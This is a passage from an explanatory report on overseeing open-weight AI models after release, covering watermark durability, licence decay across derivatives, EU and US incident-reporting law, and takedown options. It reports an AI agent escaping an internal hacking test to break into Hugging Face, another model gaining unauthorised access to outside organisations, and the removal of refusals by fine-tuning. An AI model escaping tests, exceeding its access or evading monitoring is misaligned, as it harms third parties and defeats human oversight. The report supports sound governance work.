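Both watermarks easily survived quantising and pruning, which are meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text removed most of the signal, although the training did not target the watermark. Someone fine-tuning the model could therefore do the same by accident. At 4%, the detector does no better than it would on unmarked text.

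Longer training on watermarked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning somewhat better. In an experiment with a small GPT-2 model, Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the watermark using about nine billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection was 84%, compared with 73% for the shorter training. Training for this long would be expensive for a large model, and it is unclear whether the gain would be the same.

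Several groups have since improved on these results. *MarkTune* (2025) builds on GaussMark and reports text quality close to that of watermarks added during sampling, with good resistance to changes in the weights. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) addressed merging, which takes little compute and is very common. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. At every training step, they temporarily merged the model with its unmarked original and trained it so that even the merged version would produce the watermark. With one merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation, and by up to 51. These figures are for a detector set to flag only 1% of unmarked texts by mistake.

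Fine-tuning still made the watermark much harder to detect. The detector recognised about 98% of watermarked texts before fine-tuning, but afterwards only 15–25% of those on the subject of the fine-tuning, such as mathematics, and 28–40% of those on other subjects. A model fine-tuned for fraud would therefore leave the weakest signal in fraudulent text, which is what investigators want to trace.

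*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adds a watermark by changing only the model's last layer, which computes a score for each token. The method chooses among several green lists according to the meaning of the preceding text, so the signal tends to survive paraphrasing. The detector recognised at least 99% of texts from the watermarked model as released, while flagging 1% of unmarked texts, and the watermark was harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier ones. But the developer must keep the original last layer secret, because anyone with both versions could recover the watermark by subtracting one from the other. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

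So the Partnership on AI's statement is no longer true of text from an unmodified model, but it is still nearly true of text from a model someone has fine-tuned. These experiments also used models with at most eight billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

When watermarked text is rare, even a good detector's flags are often wrong. If a social media company checks a million posts, of which 1,000 come from the watermarked model, a detector that recognises 98% of them finds 980. A 1% error rate on the rest adds 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flagged post in eleven comes from the model. If fine-tuning has cut detection to 25%, the share falls to about one in forty. Such a detector is more useful for checking a text that investigators already suspect, or for comparing large groups of texts, than for accusing individual posters.

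### Do use restrictions survive in derivatives?

A developer that forbids certain uses in its licence may want to check whether people who adapt the model pass the restrictions on. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this on Hugging Face in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They collected the records of all 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one it derives from. They used software to look for ethical-use restrictions in each licence, such as a ban on surveillance or malware. In a sample of 200 licences that people also checked, 96% of those the software flagged had such restrictions, and the software flagged 91% of those that had them.

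From these records, Xu and colleagues picked 1,916 original models with restrictions and followed 133,812 of their descendants for up to ten steps. A fine-tuned copy is one step from the original, and a quantised version of that copy is two. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

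A derivative or one of its ancestors may also have no licence information, so nobody can tell from public records which restrictions apply. After one step, the records were sufficient for only 38% of derivatives. The share rose to around half over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. Xu and colleagues define the governance horizon as the first step at which the share is 20% or less, which here is step seven.

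That number makes the situation look better than it is. Most derivatives are only a few steps from the original, and the records were already insufficient for 62% of them after the first step. With a limit of 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would be one step. The links also come from what uploaders wrote on their pages or in file names, so anyone who adapted a model and hid its origin would usually escape the count. Fingerprints might help, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explores using them to fill in missing records.

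For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, a public library of Python software packages. They started with packages under a strict licence, scored 1.0, and measured how strict the licences of dependent packages were. The average score fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas anyone who adapts a model has to restate its restrictions by hand. The comparison is loose because the strict software licences cover code sharing, not ethical use.

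They also simulated two rules that a platform could introduce for models with no licence information. Under the first, a model inherits the restrictions of its ancestors. Under the second, every model must have a declared licence, and a model with nothing to inherit counts as restricted. The table shows how the average horizon varies with how many of these models the platform covers.

| Models covered | Inheritance | Compulsory declaration |
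| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 7.0 steps | 7.3 steps |
| 50% | 7.0 steps | 8.5 steps |
| 75% | 8.5 steps | 19.8 steps |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheriting licences from ancestor models achieves little until coverage is nearly complete, because many models have no ancestor with a known licence. Compulsory declaration works better, partly by definition. A default label makes the record complete, but it may be wrong and restrict a harmless model that its maker meant to share freely.

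Two other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond derivatives. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that use-restricting AI licences are kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application built on it, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of 500 top models, and use restrictions in the licence or a separate policy on about 21%.

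A missing restriction isn't evidence of misuse. Xu and colleagues point out that the legal obligation may continue even if the label is gone. But the developer can no longer rely on public records to find out who has accepted its terms.

### One derivative from upload to private use

An invented case illustrates all these signals. An adapter wants a model that writes investment scams. He first tries the developer's hosted service, which blocks his requests and bans his account. He then downloads the weights, trains away the refusals, fine-tunes the model on scam messages and uploads the result to a public platform. Someone else uploads a quantised version under a new name. The platform eventually removes both, but by then a gang is running a copy on its own computers.

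| Stage | Signals that appear | Signals that disappear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts on the hosted service | Blocked requests, a banned account | None |
| Download and fine-tuning | One more download | The adapter's requests |
| First upload | A public page, the name of the base model, a file to test | Possibly the licence restrictions |
| Quantised upload | A second file, more downloads | The name of the base model |
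| Removal from the platform | A complaint and a record of the removal | The public pages and new download figures |
| Private use | None that the developer can see | Nearly everything else |
| Messages reach victims | Text to test for a watermark, reports to banks and police | None |

The developer's best opportunity to observe an adapted model comes between its first upload and its removal. The developer can find the page by searching for derivatives of its model, then download the file and test what it does. It can also match the quantised version to the original by comparing weights, or by checking for a fingerprint if it planted one. It doesn't know who adapted the model, and nothing in the upload connects that person to the banned account it has on file. It can see from the download counts that people are interested in the model, but not that a gang is among them.

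Removing a model makes monitoring harder, because the developer loses a public page where it could watch for new versions and read users' comments. This is seldom a good reason to leave a dangerous model online, but the developer should save the file and its records before removing it, so that it can recognise copies that turn up later.

While the gang is using the model privately, the developer has no direct signal. Blocked scam requests on its own service might suggest what the gang is doing, but the developer could see the same requests if the gang didn't exist. The next evidence comes from the victims. A bank may collect hundreds of similar messages, which the developer could test for a watermark. The adapter's fine-tuning has probably weakened the watermark most in scam messages, and many of them may be too short for a reliable result. Testing them together would help, if the bank is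 allowed to share them.

Most victims will report the theft without mentioning AI, so the case may never enter an incident database. If police later seize the gang's computers, investigators can compare the weights they find with the file the developer saved. A match could link the scam to the derivative, months after the developer first had a chance to notice it.

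## What do European and American laws require?

The main laws are the European Union's AI Act and newer statutes in California, New York and Illinois. All four put most of their duties on the developer. A developer that learns of an attack involving its published model may have only two days to tell the authorities, or may not have to report it at all, depending on how much computing power went into the model, how serious the harm was and where the developer does business.

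### What open-source models escape

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The act calls a company a "provider" if it develops such a model and places it on the European market under its own name. Offering the weights for download in Europe counts as placing the model on the market, even if the company is based elsewhere.

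Providers have several basic duties under the act, and open-source models escape some of them.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models | Open-source models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
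| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets two conditions for the exemption. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use. In the Commission's view, the developer also can't charge for the model. These conditions are easier to meet than those in the Open Source Initiative's definition.

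The exemption removes paperwork that is partly unnecessary for open models, since a company that wants to build on one can examine and test it directly. The duties on copyright and data remain because nobody can determine the training data from the weights. A developer can also fulfil these duties completely before it publishes anything.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The act grants the documentation exemption to reward transparency, but withdraws it when a model has systemic risk, because transparency does not stop anyone from misusing a dangerous model. According to the preamble, developers should also give early notice of powerful models they plan to release openly, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

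The act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. A common estimate for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which in many large models is only a fraction of the total, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 36 trillion tokens needs about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, just over the limit.

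The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the limit, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the best ones or safe for some other reason. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model reached the limit.

Compute is a rough measure of danger. DeepSeek says that DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit, although DeepSeek presented the model as comparable to leading closed ones. The Commission can designate a model below the limit if it matches the most advanced models in capability or impact, but the Commission may not notice the model until the developer has published the weights.

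### The added duties

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must track, document and report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines that run them against cyberattack.

Most companies follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). None of the signatories Soares names is Chinese. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to convince the Commission that it meets them.

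*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text, which has ten commitments on safety and security. Signatories have to write a safety framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, and decide whether those risks are acceptable. Before placing a model on the market, they also have to send a report on it to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules.

Developers do most of this work before release, so open weights do not make it impossible, but they do make it harder to show that the risk is acceptable. Under the code, safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning to a degree that suits how the developer releases the model. Refusals rarely meet that standard once the weights are public, so a developer may have to use a worst-case test to show that the risk is acceptable without counting on refusals. The code suggests holding back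 the weights at first as one mitigation.

The security commitment, by contrast, ends when the weights become public, because there is no longer anything to steal. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one people can already download. This is another relative threshold, so each more capable open-weight release exempts more models from the commitment.

### Monitoring without logs

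Signatories also have to monitor a model after release, and the code gives eleven examples of how to do this.

| Method | Suits downloaded copies? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect feedback from users | Partly | Users have to know whose model they are using |
| Offer anonymous reporting channels | Yes | Anyone can write in |
| Offer incident report forms | Yes | Hosts, adapters and victims can fill them in |
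| Pay people who find flaws | Yes | They can test the weights directly |
| Support community tests and public leaderboards | Yes | Testers can include derivatives |
| Talk regularly with affected groups | Yes | Banks or hospitals may notice harm first |
| Watch code repositories, malware, forums and social media | Yes | This finds what people share publicly |
| Support outside research | Yes | Researchers don't need the developer's permission |
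| Log inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, or use watermarks | Logs no, watermarks partly | Private copies send no logs, and fine-tuning weakens watermarks |
| Collect information on breaches of use restrictions | Partly | Public derivatives are visible, private use is not |
| Monitor what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | No | The code's example is limited to models with unpublished weights |

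Seven of the eleven suit a developer that cannot see how people use its model, so a developer can fulfil the duty with open weights even though the rule was written largely with hosted services in mind. A developer that also runs the model as a service must monitor that service too and give independent evaluators free access to the model. Publishing the weights largely provides that access.

Fulfilling the duty is a much lower bar than finding the misuse, though.

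### Which incidents, and how fast?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, says the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

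The act requires providers to report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code turns this into days, counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights | 5 days |
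| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. It does not need proof that its model caused the harm, because a reasonably likely suspicion is enough. According to act legal, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

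A developer of an open-weight model can meet these deadlines because they run from when it learns of an attack, not from the attack itself, so it may learn months late and still report on time. This gives a cynical company a reason to avoid learning about attacks. The code partly counters that by calling for signatories to consider police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for those who adapt or use their models to report incidents.

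### When an adapter becomes a provider

Anyone who changes a published model substantially enough becomes the provider of a new model and takes on duties of their own. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a change is substantial enough when it significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this is the case when the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the person making the change can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

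Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to the limit of a third of the original compute. For the model in the earlier calculation, that limit is 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, as in the heaviest attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 9 × 10^19 operations, or about 1/40,000 of the limit. Training a model to stop refusing requests usually takes even less.

The Commission chose a high limit so that people could build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. Most of those who build on existing models could not write the documentation that the act requires of a provider. According to the Commission, even those who cross the limit have to document only their changes and the new training data.

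The compute limit measures how much work the adapter did, but a small change can be very dangerous. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result is usually not a provider, while the original developer remains responsible for a model that behaves quite differently. Freshfields' description of the underlying test leaves some room for a stricter reading, in which removing safeguards could count as a significant change in systemic risk however little compute it takes. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could adopt that reading. For now, the Commission expects adapters to become providers only in exceptional cases.

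The limit applies only to anyone other than the original developer. If the original developer trains its own model further, it legally remains the same model, however much compute the training uses, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

An adapter may also have duties as the provider of an AI system, meaning a working product that contains a model. The company that weakened its medical chatbot is almost certainly not the provider of a new general-purpose model, but since August 2026 it has had to make sure patients know they are talking to AI. If the chatbot counts as a medical device that EU law classes as high-risk, much stricter rules will apply from August 2028.

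Developers outside Europe can avoid the provider role by explicitly excluding use in the EU. If a company builds the model into a product for the European market anyway, that company becomes the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A small European firm could thus become responsible for a model it did not help train, without the records needed to document it.

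### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so it does not qualify for the extra time.

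Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the AI Office can escalate from requesting information to evaluating a model itself to requiring the provider to act. The highest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The AI Office can easily evaluate a published model because it can download the weights. It can also count the parameters, but it needs the developer's records to determine how many tokens were used in training, and therefore whether training exceeded 10^25 operations.

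Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "may request", as a last step, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply, so the request is closer to an order than it sounds. However, no provider can collect the copies that other people hold.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers received requests. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients, so it is unclear how many of them develop open-weight models.

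*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions included how companies monitor the use of their models. In reply, a developer of an open-weight model would have to explain what it does about downloaded copies.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on models. These are especially useful for monitoring open-weight models because the people who notice a problem often have no connection to the developer.

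The AI Office has too few staff to look closely at many models. Soares reports that 34 people work on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission prefers informal dialogue with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* calls for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. It also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and argues that the EU should be able to check claims about compute and test results.

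### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, compromising part of the platform's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the public and the AI Office. In a separate case that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

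Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the intrusion, but that it may not cover similar incidents in future. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as raising the question of whether the act covers escapes from a test at all, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the act's research exemption excludes testing.

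The sceptics rely mainly on the act's definitions. Huxiu points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. If a company has only tested a model and never released it, there may be no provider and so nobody with a duty to report.

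There are several reasons to think that EU law covers models before release. The Commission applies the systemic-risk duties from the moment a model reaches the compute threshold, which normally happens before release. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidelines treat everything the developer does with a model after its main training run as part of one lifecycle, including work before release. The Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". And if a company has already released one version of a model, it is harder to argue that an internal version falls outside the law.

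These replies fit the act's purpose better, because a model that escapes from a laboratory can do as much damage as one that people can buy. But neither guidelines nor a voluntary code can change a definition in the act, and its wording supports the sceptics' reading when no version of the model has reached the market.

Even if the act covers the model, the harm has to fit the definition of a serious incident. A break-in is not on the act's list by itself, but it might qualify if it causes serious harm to property or exposes personal data in breach of fundamental rights. The code, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

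OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews as cited by Constantin. In November the Commission asked for more. Uuk lists questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

For open-weight models, the dispute matters mainly before release, because a model is clearly on the market once its developer publishes the weights in Europe. But a worst-case test for hacking has to take place before then. If the sceptics are right, the developer might not have to report a model that escapes during that test, even though the escaped version could be more dangerous than the one later published.

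### The ban on systems that make sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban also applies to open-source systems, because the act's general exemption for them does not cover prohibited practices.

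The ban applies to systems, and a file of weights needs at least some software around it to become one. A website that undresses people in photographs is an obvious target, even if it runs on an open-weight model that somebody else trained. An adapter who fine-tunes a model for this purpose and publishes it with a program to run it is also at serious risk of violating the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers an adapter who uploads only the weights.

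General-purpose image models are the hardest case because many of them could produce such images after a little fine-tuning, whatever their makers intended. If regulators treated that possibility as enough to break the law, hardly any capable open image model could lawfully be part of a European product. If they instead consider a product's purpose and safeguards, a company can use an open model as long as it adds effective filters. The model's developer can help by removing sexual images and pictures of children from the training data.

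Criminal law mostly covers people who make such images at home with a private copy, because the AI Act's rules for people who use AI systems don't apply to purely personal activity. The ban should therefore affect businesses and public websites more than private use, and the earlier example of images of classmates is largely private use.

### Three American states

The United States has no comparable federal law, but three states regulate developers of the largest models.

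| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Notable duty | Report incidents within 15 days | Report incidents within 72 hours | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

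SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. The model in the earlier calculation, which uses 50 billion parameters per token, would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold through ordinary training. Many open-weight models will therefore be classified as having systemic risk under EU law but not as frontier models under California law.

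California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Part of the framework covers the security of "unreleased model weights", so the security duty also ends when the weights are published. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue, but only the large ones face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model doesn't become a frontier developer unless they use an enormous amount of computing power themselves.

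The statute defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

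A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". Even a very damaging attack may not qualify if a gang directs the model closely.

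The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, which helps when the developer can't see them.

New York's amended law follows California's text closely, including its definition of an incident, but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and the state has opened registration for large developers.

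Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Huxiu notes that the Illinois law names developing a model as a trigger for regulation, although the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. The Illinois audits, like those under the White House accord, can examine an open-weight developer's decisions before release but not the copies already in circulation.

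None of the California provisions directly settles whether harm caused by a modified copy of a model counts as a reportable incident. The developer has to report incidents "pertaining to" its own frontier models, and it could argue that a model someone else has modified is no longer its own. The better reading is probably that such harm can count. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and a risk can be catastrophic because deployment materially contributes to it. It would be odd to include modification in the definition and then ignore what the modified model does. The same argument applies to New York's law to the extent that its wording matches.

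### One cyberattack under three laws

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU's code and publishes a model under the permissive MIT licence. The model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. An anonymous developer then trains it to stop refusing requests, improves its hacking skills and shares the modified model.

In March 2027, a gang uses this derivative to attack a hospital group with sites in Germany, California and New York. The gang chooses the targets and approves each important step. The hospitals lose their computer systems for nine days, three patients die, and the damage comes to $400 million. Ten days after the attack, the police tell the company that a modified copy of its model was used to carry out much of it.

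European law treats the model as having systemic risk because its training used more than 10^25 operations. Whoever adapted it used far too little compute to become a provider, so the company is the only provider. The company should report, because under the code a signatory's model can be involved directly or indirectly. The company could object that the derivative isn't its model, but that objection is weak for the same reason.

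For the deaths alone, the company would have ten days from the call to report, but the cyberattack shortens this to five. The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption was irreversible. The hospitals recovered their systems after nine days, which suggests that it wasn't, but a careful company might still report within two days, since a report isn't an admission of fault. If the company had not signed the code, it would have to report without undue delay, with no fixed number of days.

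In California, the company probably has nothing to report. Three deaths and $400 million are far below the catastrophic level. The gang supervised the model, so no one lost control of it. People changed the weights and patients died as a result, but the licence allowed anyone to make changes, so these were not unauthorised. New York's law has similar text, so the company probably has nothing to report there either.

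Small changes to the case can reverse that result:

| Version of the case | EU, for a signatory | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | Report within 5 days, or 2 if the disruption was irreversible | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| The licence forbids changing the model for cyberattacks | Same | Arguably 15 days | Arguably 72 hours |
| Damage of $1.5 billion, and the model attacks without meaningful human oversight | Same | 15 days | 72 hours |

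Under the restrictive licence, the company may have a duty to report because it tried to prevent misuse, whereas the MIT licence would authorise the same modification. Lawmakers probably had stolen weights in mind, not published ones, and a court might distinguish breaching a licence from breaking into a server. Even so, a developer that wanted to avoid reports would have another reason to choose a permissive licence.

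The penalties also differ. If the company failed to report, the EU could fine it 3% of its turnover, which would be $60 million, while California could seek at most $1 million per violation.

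## What can be done when a published model proves dangerous?

A company that reports an attack may have met its legal duty, but the attackers still have the model. In the hospital case, the gang can use its derivative again the next day, and so can anyone else who downloaded it. The developer can't shut down any of those copies, but it can still respond in several ways, most of which need someone else's help.

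| Response | Who can act | Effect on copies already downloaded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop distributing the model | Developer, host | None |
| Change the licence | Developer | Usually none |
| Publish a corrected version | Developer | Helps only people who switch to it |
| Warn hosts and adapters | Developer | Hosts can replace or filter the copies they run, and adapters can retest theirs |
| Ask for the removal of derivatives | Developer asks, host decides | None |
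| Alert the authorities | Anyone | Police can seize copies from people they identify |
| Help those under threat | Developer, host, authorities | The copies still work but may do less harm |

### What each response achieves

Taking the files down makes new copies harder to get, but it also affects people who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that needs to reinstall the model or a researcher repeating an experiment. The developer should keep the model's page online so that people who already have the files can find out what went wrong.

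The Partnership on AI suggests that plans for retiring a model include changing its licence to limit or forbid further use. But new terms normally bind only people who obtain the model under them, so someone who downloaded it under the MIT licence can generally go on using and sharing it. Other licences give the developer grounds to act against misuse, if the developer discovers it. The OpenRAIL licences, as Gorwa and Veale explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), end a user's permission if that person uses the model for a forbidden purpose, such as trying to predict who will commit crimes.

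Warnings are most useful to companies that run the model for others. If a host such as Together installs a corrected version, all its customers who use the model can get the fix at once. People who adapt the model are harder to contact because the developer rarely knows who they are. Hugging Face lets developers require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading. The developer could use those details to send warnings, but they wouldn't reach people who got the files from somebody else.

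A developer can also search for dangerous modified versions of its model and ask hosts to remove them. If its licence allows any modification, it has no legal claim against whoever made them and has to rely on the host's rules. Public authorities have stronger powers over hosts and people they can identify, but they can't retrieve private copies, even through a recall under the EU's AI Act.

Helping the people under threat is the only response that can work against every copy, including those nobody knows about. A developer that learns its model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw can run the model on widely used programs and report the flaws to their maintainers. If criminals use a model to imitate voices, banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. For sexual images, IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) recommends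 removing "nudifying" apps from app stores, blocking searches for them and cutting off their payments. These measures make the images harder to produce and sell, but they do little for a victim whose classmate runs a model at home.

### Why a corrected version is not a recall

A corrected version of an open-weight model helps only the people who choose to install it. A careful clinic will probably install it, but a criminal who prefers the old version has no reason to.

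The fix doesn't pass to existing derivatives either. The company that sells the medical chatbot would have to download the corrected model, repeat its own fine-tuning and test the result again, since the fine-tuning might damage the new safeguards too. Announcing a fix also reveals to attackers the flaw in every copy that nobody has updated.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI, shows how long an old version can stay in use. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found hundreds of pieces of child sexual abuse material in its training data. Stability AI says it used filtered data for later versions, and Hugging Face encouraged people to use a variant that suppresses inappropriate images. Yet in August 2024, according to IEEE Spectrum, version 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than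 six million downloads in a month. Many of those users probably had harmless reasons, such as relying on tools and derivatives that worked only with the old version.

### How hosts act

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describing the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion on the model's page, where the uploader can answer and outsiders can see how the company handles the complaint. The discussion *Legal issue(s)* shows how Hugging Face responded when someone sought the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in an intellectual property dispute. The company marked the model's rights as disputed and asked Runway and Stability AI to reply in public, but the model stayed online.

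Public reporting works better for ownership disputes than for dangerous models. A person who finds a model made to produce sexual images of her may not want to say so on the model's public page, and the discussion there could lead more people to the model before anyone removes it. A private channel for urgent reports would avoid both problems, and the host could publish the reasons for its decision afterwards.

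Hosts can do several things short of removal. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes four steps for high-risk models:

- It can lower a model's visibility, so that fewer people come across it. Anyone with the link can still download it.
- It can ask the uploader to restrict access, so that people have to meet conditions first.
- It can ask the uploader to make the model private.
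- It can disable access to the model.

Hugging Face can also suspend or close an account, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms. People who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body. Suspension stops an uploader from publishing more models under that name, but not from opening another account.

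The milder steps are useful when a model has legitimate uses. For example, restricted access lets researchers study hate speech with a model that produces it, without offering the model to everyone. But each approved person can make another copy, so restricting access works only if the host or uploader checks who is asking.

### What the platforms forbid

Hugging Face and GitHub both prohibit models for making sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented, but their rules differ in breadth.

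| | Hugging Face | GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden models | A long list, including those for harassment, fraud, malware and non-consensual sexual content | AI tools for child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or non-consensual sexual images |
| How the platform judges them | Where the model came from, how its developer handles it and how people use it | The project in context, including its settings, marketing, documentation, links and support |
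| Duty before upload | Reduce the risk that people could use the content to make child abuse or pro-terror material | None in the rule on AI tools |

ConductAtlas labels the pre-upload duty as applying to Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside its list when developments in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. GitHub limits its rule on AI tools to three uses, though its other policies still apply. Someone adapting a model can predict GitHub's decisions more easily, but Hugging Face can respond faster to unforeseen dangers.

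Tse and colleagues name ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, alongside these two as a place to inspect and download models. Chinese law requires platforms to remove content the state prohibits, so ModelScope may remove models that Western platforms would keep. A developer that wants to withdraw a model from all three has to ask each separately.

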